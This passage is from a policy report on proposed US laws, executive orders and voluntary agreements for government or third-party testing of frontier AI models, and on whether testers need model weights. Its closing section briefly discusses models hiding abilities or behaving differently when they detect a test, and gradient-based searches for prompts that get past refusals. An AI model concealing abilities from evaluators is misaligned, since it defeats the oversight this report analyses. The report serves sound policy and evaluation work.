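| "Provide" the weights on request (S. 2938) | No, if the request is valid | Only if the Secretary agrees | Yes, on the natural reading |

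The American AI Security Act would leave much of this to regulations, and a developer could challenge a rule that stretched "access" to include delivery of the weights. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of a law merely because the law is ambiguous. Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. If it authorised the Commerce Department to define "access", the department could more easily defend a demanding rule, but developers would be less certain about what they might later have to supply.

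A developer that misreads the access rule also risks penalties. Under S. 5061, the director of NIST would decide whether a provider had broken the rule and report violations to the Attorney General. A company that insisted on an on-site inspection could then have seven days to withdraw a product already on sale, or face fines while it disputed the rule's wording. Most companies would probably try to agree the form of access with the NSA beforehand, and the NSA would have the stronger bargaining position.

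If Congress wants testing without government custody of the weights, it could avoid most of these disputes by listing the kinds of access it requires rather than leaving the question to judges. A statute could require developers to provide a version of the model without safeguards, a way to train it further, and supervised inspection of the weights, while stating that they need not transfer a copy. It could allow delivery for classified tests that cannot be run any other way.

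### OpenAI's proposal for tests without a veto

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which proposes a federal law requiring the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend ways to reduce the risks but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

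The duty would begin only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. OpenAI also wants CAISI to have classified computers that can run frontier evaluations, either government-owned or supplied under agreements with commercial providers. Running a model on those computers would put at least one copy of its weights outside the developer's usual systems. A commercial provider might hold that copy under terms the developer had accepted. The proposal separately calls for companies to protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal employees.

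Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, annotated OpenAI's proposal clause by clause in a commentary of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). She objects most strongly to the rule that lets a developer release a model if CAISI misses its deadline, because more models will go out untested as the agency becomes more overloaded. She would either fund CAISI to keep pace with releases or give it a limited extension when it runs late. The American AI Security Act includes such an extension, but that bill, too, lets a developer go ahead if the government still has not finished.

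Khan accepts that there is value in not giving a single government censor the power to block a company's release. She thinks publicity and the threat of liability could work well enough for most risks. They are much less useful against a biological attack or a loss of control, because a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo the damage. A week after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a framework that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

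Funding may matter as much as legal powers. Khan estimates that the Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, so she expects the shortage to be in expert staff and classified facilities. CAISI would have to recruit from a small group of people whom AI companies can pay far more. Many would come from the companies whose models they would test, and OpenAI's proposal includes no rules on conflicts of interest.

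The testers would also need agreed methods. OpenAI wants CAISI to measure loss of control and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure either. CAISI would develop the methods with the companies and rely partly on their data, so the companies could influence what counts as dangerous even if officials wrote the final standard. Khan recommends published methods, independent checks and a final standard written by the public body.

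OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI could do its job, working state laws would disappear with nothing effective to replace them. California's law on frontier models is already in force. Congress could reduce this danger by having the override take effect only after CAISI had shown it could complete evaluations on time, but this would also delay the single national standard that companies want.

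Her analysis nevertheless supports government testing in one respect. She argues that because the United States has only about five frontier developers, officials might be able to assess them directly, sooner and more independently than a private assessment industry that would have to start from nothing. That could change if the number of models grew quickly.

### Courts and contracts as enforcement

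On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. WLRN named Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, then the Republican majority leader, as the senators behind a revived safety bill. In their talks, they considered a different way to stop a dangerous model, in which government auditors would examine models and the government would go to federal court to block a release. By 29 September, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled.

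Under a court-based system, officials would have to persuade a judge before they could keep a model off the market, and the developer could challenge their evidence. This would protect companies from an arbitrary or politically motivated refusal. The process could be slow, although federal judges can issue temporary orders within days. Classified tests would be especially difficult to handle, because the developer would want to see how the government had reached its conclusion.

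Such a system would probably also reduce the need for weights. To block a model, the government would have to prove that it was dangerous, and a recording of the model breaking into a realistic test network would be good evidence whether or not the testers had the weights. Looking inside a model is most useful when it fails a test and the testers want to know why. A suspicion that the model might be hiding its abilities could justify more testing, but it would be a weak basis for asking a judge to block the model.

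Congress could also use the government's position as a customer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that endorsed S. 2938, has proposed requiring companies that want to sell AI to the government to submit their models for testing. OpenAI's proposal also includes a procurement condition. A contract could specify what access officials received, where any copy of the weights would be stored and when officials had to delete it. A company that disliked the terms could decline the contract.

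That freedom to decline is also the plan's main weakness. A developer that earned most of its money from private customers might give up federal contracts rather than delay a launch, and a company that didn't want to sell to the government would escape review entirely. The condition would work best on the large developers that already cooperate with federal testers, and least on a newcomer that released a powerful model for free.

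### Prospects from January 2027

Warner's bills and the American AI Security Act will lapse unless the current Congress passes them in its last weeks. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's package was unlikely to pass in its existing form before the session ended, but expected some of its themes to carry over into 2027. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Intelligence. If it lapses, its sponsors will have to start again in committee.

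Gottheimer, whose party will control the House in the next Congress, wants to begin with national security and critical infrastructure. He has said he will judge that Congress by whether the House can pass a good bill and work with senators to get it "across the finish line". His approach will compete with the FRONTIER Act, which relies on licensed private evaluators and which Lori Trahan is already reworking. One law could combine the two approaches, with private evaluators checking a company's general safety practices and the NSA or CAISI handling tests that need classified knowledge.

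The Senate will be harder, because even if every Democrat supported a bill, it would normally need four Republican votes to reach 60. Cruz blocked Warner's attempt at quick passage, but he had also taken part in the talks on government auditors, so he may not oppose every form of compulsory testing. A bill that sent disputes to the courts might win over Republicans who would not give an agency a veto.

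If Congress passed a testing mandate, Trump could refuse to sign it. The American AI Security Act comes closest to the mandatory licensing that his June executive order disclaims, because developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to release a model. A testing requirement that gave the government no power to block a release would be easier to defend to him, and OpenAI has already proposed one.

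## The case for voluntary testing agreements

Congress might take years to pass a testing law that Trump would sign, but voluntary testing already exists, and the executive branch can expand it without new legislation. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme for AI models by executive order without authority from an existing statute. A president without such a statute can create only a voluntary scheme.

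Supporters also think that voluntary testing works better. Once a law defines what a developer must supply, the developer's lawyers will look for the minimum that complies. A developer that volunteers usually wants something from the test, such as a warning about a flaw before release or an opinion from people who have seen classified material. The best evidence for this argument is that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, although no law requires them to. This evidence is hard to weigh because the United States has no compulsory scheme for comparison. Developers may also have mixed motives. A person familiar with the White House's plans said that companies wanted to be in the government's "good graces", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

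An agency can also change an agreement faster than Congress can amend a statute. By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements, and NIST says the new ones are flexible enough to allow a quick response to advances in AI. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in October that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026). Robinson was arguing for "hard law", but a law that described today's testing methods in detail could be out of date within a year. However, CAISI renegotiated the agreements partly to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary, and a later secretary who cared less about testing could narrow them just as easily.

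The administration's argument is mostly about speed. Trump told reporters he called off the signing of an earlier version of his June order because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. When he signed the order, the White House said that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Republic World's *Trump Signs AI Security Order Targeting Frontier Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google*, which reports both statements, also quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calling the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction". Licensing can delay every model it covers, including the harmless ones, while a voluntary test should delay a release only when the developer agrees to wait.

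### What the agreements provide

The first agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would receive access to their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements to their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company that withdrew would probably face no legal penalty.

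The May 2026 agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for joint research and for evaluations before and after release. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

Neither of NIST's announcements mentions weights. A developer can provide "access to major new models" through an interface, with or without safeguards. Jackson's headline described the companies as "Handing Over Frontier Models For Testing", but the underlying announcement promised only access. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it said it had "previewed our plans and the models' capabilities" with the government, which suggests a briefing or demonstration rather than delivery of the weights.

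It is less clear whether the provision for classified testing involves transferring weights. Classified computers cannot normally connect to a company's public service, so someone may have to install a copy of the model on them. Because NIST's announcements only summarise the agreements, they can't rule out a transfer, but they contain no evidence that CAISI has received any weights.

The UK AISI also depends on developers' consent, because no British statute requires them to give it access. The 2024 announcement names it as a partner in advising OpenAI and Anthropic. That November, the two institutes published results from their joint pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases, the testers could get around the model's built-in safeguards. Voluntary access was enough for the institutes to make and publish this finding, but neither could have required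 Anthropic to act on it.

### Executive Order 14409

The June order created a second voluntary scheme alongside CAISI's agreements and gave the NSA a much larger role. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, lead the work. They must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the text published in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI.

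The agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how good a model is at advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials, and a model that scores above it is a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark measures only cyber ability, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

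Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot run it to find out whether a model qualifies. The order instead lets the developer ask the government while the model is still under development. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days". The order counts back from the date when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although many news reports describe the period as 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to release its model to a group of banks on 31 March and to the public in May. The government's window would open on 1 March at the earliest. Officials could still be studying the model in April, but the order would not entitle them to more time before the banks received it. Thirty days is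 the maximum, so a developer could offer ten. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, disloyal insiders, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These cover several things that S. 2938 leaves out, including limits on what officials may do with a model. But the order leaves the content of each requirement to a later framework, and its closing section states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. A company that wanted an enforceable promise would need a contract or have to rely on other law.

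The government also helps choose the trusted partners. The aim is defensive, since an electricity company that can use a powerful model before criminals can has time to find and repair weaknesses in its systems. Elsewhere, the order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools. Early access is also commercially valuable, and AI companies had previously decided who received it. Londoño objected that the order didn't explain how officials would pick the partners. He called the discretion it gives the NSA director a "dangerous precedent" that the government could use against companies it was in a dispute with.

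The scheme ends with a clause stating that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the language, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The clause stops officials from treating this part of the order as a source of licensing power, but it does not limit any powers they hold under other laws.

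### The drafts

In early May the administration was weighing a stronger option, a formal government role in vetting all new models before release, according to a New York Times report relayed in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials already preferred giving the government first access but no power to block a release.

By 20 May the plan was voluntary, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The draft that Trump declined to sign the next day would have given the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order set the limit at 30 days and required the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary as well. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies these as the two notable changes. Pompilio (2026),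 in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, likewise found the final text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Trump's last-minute objections therefore seem to have changed little except the length of the review, although shortening it by two months makes a big difference to a company with a launch date.

### The unpublished framework

The order left most of the practical terms to a framework, which the agencies had to design by 1 August. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House has kept it private. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

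Officials presented the framework on 4 August to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with some smaller firms. People briefed on the meetings described its terms to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
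- It excludes open models, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the review, only some government employees may use a model, and detailed logs must show who did.
- The model has to stay in a high-security environment.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

The fourth term is the closest thing in the public record to a sign that the government might hold weights under a voluntary scheme. Axios uses the word "stored", which would not describe a model that the government only queries over a connection. But Axios doesn't specify whose environment it is, and it could be the developer's own data centre or a commercial cloud approved for classified work.

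Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. Testing these versions makes the results more likely to apply to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems and doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The excluded open models include the leading Chinese ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. A scheme that depends on goodwill can hardly reach developers in a rival country, but a US mandate would also have trouble reaching them.

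The secrecy weakens the claim that voluntary rules are easy to work with. Officials at the August meeting did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so companies have been relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Sources also said it was still unclear how a company should approach the government, or who would review its model.

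Companies that were not at the meeting know even less, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some in the industry worried these companies would not opt in to a review they knew so little about. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in a post quoted in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). But the companies at the meeting did accept the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders still cannot check whether the confidentiality and security terms are adequate, which matters a great deal if the arrangement involves copies of models.

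### A licence in all but name?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that companies can no longer really refuse. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" and notes that the framework was still secret. He sets out his reasoning in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

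Conner's main evidence is the sequence of events. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would start as a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and the model came out the next day. Conner concludes that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and acted accordingly.

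The administration disputes this. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals for private releases. OpenAI broke no rule by agreeing to wait, and it might have agreed anyway, because a company about to release a powerful hacking tool has its own reasons to give defenders access first.

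Still, OpenAI wanted to launch, the government asked it not to, and the wider release came 13 days later, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme that companies may freely decline. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, later said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The article suggests that this could amount to jawboning, in which officials use threats to get what they have no legal power to order.

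People with different politics have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation attacked Senator Blackburn's bill as a threat to American technology. Its June post, *What Should Be Done* (2026), argues that the order was really creating an involuntary "licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what the Biden administration had done.

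Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. But he worries about the lack of limits. He writes that without published rules, officials could secretly make one political party a trusted partner before an election and shut out the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor launched. He also cites the administration's contract dispute with Anthropic as a reason not to assume good faith. As safeguards, he proposes compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override, whatever legal authority the president relies on.

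That last condition matters because a testing statute would not solve the problem by itself. S. 2938 has no deadline for requests and no appeal procedure, so a company could be worse off under it than under the present arrangement. Unless Congress also limited export controls, officials could keep using them as a threat after a mandate passed. The de facto licensing argument therefore supports writing down the government's powers and their limits. It does not show that the government needs more access than it gets now, let alone the weights.

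The case for voluntary agreements is weaker if developers cooperate because they fear export controls, since their cooperation is then poor evidence that people share more when nobody compels them. The GPT-5.6 launch also shows that a release can be delayed without a licensing law.

### Testing without consequences

Emma Hatheway (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, published in Tech Policy Press on 7 May, before Trump signed the order. She argues that "merely reviewing a model without consequence does not equate with meaningful oversight". The signed order fits her description, because it would let a developer release a model a week after testers found that it could break into a hospital's network.

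One reply is that a review can be useful even if nobody can block the model's release. NIST says the CAISI agreements lead to voluntary product improvements, and most developers would presumably rather fix a dangerous flaw than have officials know they ignored it. The June order also creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies find software vulnerabilities and distribute repairs. A month's warning of what a model can do gives them a head start, whatever the developer decides. Early warning works reasonably well for cyberattacks, because engineers can repair software quickly, but badly for biological weapons, because no agency can develop and distribute a vaccine in 30 days.

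The other reply is that the government can impose consequences, as it did on Anthropic in June. But those powers come from outside the testing scheme, and officials have used them with little public explanation. A developer cannot know beforehand whether failing a test will lead to friendly advice or an export order. Hatheway's complaint and Conner's are compatible, because the scheme itself specifies no consequences and officials have improvised them.

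Hatheway also doubts the reviewers' independence. She points out that CAISI describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and she thinks that a process designed jointly with the companies under review cannot be independent of them. Companies did see a draft of the framework and send back changes, which supports her view. This seems hard to avoid in a voluntary scheme, because officials have to offer terms that companies will accept.

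She proposes instead a network of research institutes at universities or nonprofits, with their own computers and stable funding, to test models before and after release and publish the results. The institutes would examine privacy and the reliability of information as well as national security. She does not explain what would require developers to give the institutes access, and she acknowledges that developers often deny full access to researchers they have no relationship with.

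The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outsiders, but in a narrower role. The six companies agreed to have third-party auditors assess whether their internal controls and detection systems work, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the companies also committed to third-party evaluations. Neither summary mentions access for a government agency, so a company could apparently keep these commitments without letting the government test its model.

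## The case for licensed private evaluators

Auditors like those in the White House accord could also work under a binding law. Congress would set the companies' duties, and a federal office would decide which private organisations were competent and independent enough to check compliance. These evaluators would inspect the companies and report their findings, so officials could learn about a dangerous model without holding its weights or even running it.

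Private firms can offer salaries that CAISI cannot, and they have less reason than a signals intelligence agency to want a hacking model for themselves. They could examine a company's security and decision-making as well as its model. Brundage and colleagues recommend this broader scope and describe rigorous auditing as a practical route to "justified trust" in companies' claims.

The case for licensed private evaluators depends on whether officials can rely on the evaluators' reports. If they can't, officials will want to repeat the tests and will need their own access to the model weights.

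### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, works this idea out in detail. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 July, a developer's duties grow with its size:

- **Any frontier developer**, meaning one that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish a report on each new model it releases. It must also tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
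- **A large developer** has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow the plan, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
- **A very large developer** has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also retain a licensed evaluator, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation.

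The licensed evaluator judges whether the developer's plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including risk from models the developer uses only internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, which is a large judgement to give a private firm. Each firm proposes its own methods when it applies for a licence, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security has to find them adequate.

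Evaluators may access "unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for their work. This clause doesn't mention weights, though the bill does so several times elsewhere. Developers must protect unpublished weights from theft and tampering, and must report any theft. Only one passage treats weights as something to audit, and it would bar states from making developers open their "model weights, training data, source code" to outside assessors.

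The evaluators' clause covers "systems" and "all other information", which are broad terms, so an evaluator that needed to look inside a model would probably win the right to inspect the weights. The developer could argue that the drafters deliberately left weights out of this clause, since they named them in the other passage. The evaluator would be much less likely to win a copy, because the developer may impose reasonable security rules to protect its trade secrets, and keeping the weights on its own machines seems an obvious one. The evaluator must describe any material restriction in its report, and a developer that wrongly refuses access faces fines of up to $1 million a day.

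The text does not require a licensed evaluator to test a model before release, although regulations might. If an evaluator delivers a report in January and the developer launches a more capable model in March, the next regular report might not arrive until July. The evaluator must report within seven days if it concludes that its January findings no longer hold, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, but the developer does not have to wait for either before launching. As a way to ensure national-security testing before release, this is weaker than the NSA review in the American AI Security Act.

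### What the Commerce Department could demand or halt

Commerce officials could obtain the evaluator's full report and its supporting materials on request. If the evaluator had recorded a model's activations during a test, those recordings would probably count as supporting materials. A demand for the weights themselves would be hard to justify, because the clause covers only what supports the report and provides only for "access".

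The Secretary of Commerce could, however, suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An evaluator that finds such a risk must alert the Secretary within 72 hours. Suppose the Secretary then serves a provisional order on 5 June:

1. The order takes effect immediately. The Secretary would normally have given the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too urgent.
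2. The company has until 15 June to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses by 20 July at the latest. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on a new finding.
4. The company can then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Before that point, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

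Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover retrained versions of the model unless the Secretary provided otherwise.

If the department has published relevant test methods, the Secretary must apply them before making the finding that a final order requires. Yet the bill gives the department no right of access to the model, so its assessment would have to rely on the evaluator's material or the company's cooperation. This is the greatest weakness of a scheme without government access, since the Secretary could have to defend an order in court based on tests that no official had run.

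The procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would address part of Conner's complaint about improvised powers. But an official who gave another reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign users, could argue that the limit did not apply.

### From the June draft to Trahan's rewrite

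The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) changed considerably in the seven weeks before its introduction. In the discussion draft, CAISI would have licensed the evaluators, and any frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before would have needed one. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have had to tell the Attorney General within seven days, but only if the danger came from the developer's failure to comply with the audit rules. The requirement would not have covered a dangerous model whose developer had followed the rules.

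The July text added the emergency orders and removed the draft's three-year expiry date. It also deleted the developers' express right to impose "access limitations" on evaluators, which makes refusing them access to the weights slightly harder to defend. But it raised the size threshold so far that many fewer companies would need a licensed evaluator, and it dropped the section that would have written CAISI and its funding into law.

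Trahan's reported rewrite would broaden incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. It would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. A state could then presumably require developers to show auditors their weights, which the July text would prevent. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

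### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but could not halt it on its own, and no other agency could suspend it.

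The grounds for a halt are narrower than in the FRONTIER Act. The casualty and damage thresholds are the same, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. On this account, a model that could help someone make a nerve agent or a nuclear device would not qualify. Baker Botts points out that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused harm on the required scale. A judge would not have to wait for such harm, however, because the test is whether a model poses a foreseeable risk.

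| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators? | CAISI, by licence | Under Secretary of Commerce, by licence | Commerce Department, by registration |
| Whom do they alert to imminent danger? | Attorney General, within seven days | Secretary of Commerce, within 72 hours | Commerce Department, within 72 hours |
| Who can halt a dangerous model? | No specific power; courts can order compliance with the act | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the department's request |

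Critics attacked the draft quickly. The blogger thezvi argues in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic seems to worry more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. The post also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who calls the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock concedes that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit those powers, because a president could easily abuse them against a company he disliked.

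Anthropic was the target of June's export directive and has an obvious interest here, but that episode also makes Bullock's point reasonable. He thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions for auditors' access to information, though he considers them unfinished and open to constitutional objections.

### Examiners inside the companies

A company can prepare what an evaluator sees if the evaluator visits only twice a year. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes stationing independent examiners inside the developers. The framework may be the outline that Rep. Sara Jacobs's office released with Maloy and Beyer on 19 November, but this is unconfirmed.

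The framework starts with a common hazard scale, based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for work with dangerous germs. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the scale. It would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, and the safeguards required at each level. The examiners would then check that each company had the safeguards required for its models.

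The framework cites federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories, as precedents for resident examiners. In all three cases, the people on site are government employees. Resident examiners for AI could therefore be closer to licensed private evaluation or to direct government testing, depending on who employs them.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation favours government staff, and its blueprint (ARI 2026) would have federal examiners check each developer against binding standards. ARI describes how this might work at an invented company called Unicorn. Forty-five days before Unicorn starts using a new model internally, it notifies the government through the resident team, which has known about the model for months. A separate group of specialists from a national laboratory then comes to test the model.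 These specialists test for the same kind of danger at every developer, so they can compare models across companies, which no single company can do.

Resident examiners could reduce the need for the government to hold model weights, because they would work where the weights are already kept. But ARI's specialists work in isolation and under government control, which might still require putting a copy of the model on machines the developer does not run.

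### Evaluators paid by the companies they examine

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them. AI evaluators would face a similar temptation, and they would have fewer clients. An evaluator with two of the roughly five US frontier developers as clients could lose half its income over one harsh report.

Anthropic's draft would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its annual audits, and bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other. It leaves most of the detail for licensed evaluators to regulations, though applicants must prove that they are independent of the AI industry. Evaluators would still have a reason to please developers who might hire them again.

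The FRONTIER Act does give evaluators some reason to be careful. An evaluator loses its licence if models it has verified prove inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It must also send each report to the government and the company at the same time. But the bill protects evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Some protection may be unavoidable, since few firms could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster, but it removes the threat of lawsuits that helps keep ordinary auditors careful.

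ARI would bring in accredited private verifiers "only when a robust market that can resist capture exists". They would then assist the government's examiners. A simpler remedy for capture would be for the Under Secretary to assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. The June draft already allowed CAISI to charge large developers for its costs, but both House texts leave the choice of evaluator to the company.

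### Capacity and clearances

Gottheimer doubts that private testers could replace a government review, and the current evidence on their capacity mostly supports him. Brundage and colleagues find that even the best third-party assessments lack features standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information.

A legal duty would give evaluators paying customers, and the FRONTIER Act would let them subcontract specialist work. But the Act also allows a long wait. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first evaluator with room for a client got its licence in January 2028, the largest developers would have until January 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until July 2029. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin. The June draft set a fixed deadline of one year after enactment.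 That would have been faster, but it might have required companies to hire evaluators before any existed.

The lack of clearances is easier to fix. Private contractors run Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and their employees work with nuclear weapons secrets. The government could also clear an AI evaluator's staff, though the FRONTIER Act does not provide for this. But if a classified test required sending a copy of the weights to the evaluator or a government facility, hiring a private firm would not avoid the transfer.

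## Do the weights tell an evaluator more than an interface does?

Working on a model's weights is worth the risk of theft only if testers learn something they could not learn through an interface. An agency may want to know what a model can do now, what it could do after a thief or a customer trained it further, or whether it is hiding an ability or behaving differently because it has detected a test. An interface with the safeguards turned off can show most of what the model can do now. If the interface also allows fine-tuning, it can show much of what a thief could gain by training the model further. Hidden abilities are hard to find at any level of access, and experiments on them have produced conflicting results.

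### The argument for looking inside

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They begin with the point that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so even if ten thousand fail, the next one might succeed.

Testers who can work on the weights have better ways to search for problems. They can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the calculation would move the output towards a chosen result, and use them to guide the search for a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. They can also change the activations directly instead of searching for a prompt, or examine the activations for information. For example, an auditor might worry that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Conversations can supply examples of this but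 cannot rule it out. Finding no trace of the user's politics in the activations would be much better evidence that the model was not adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

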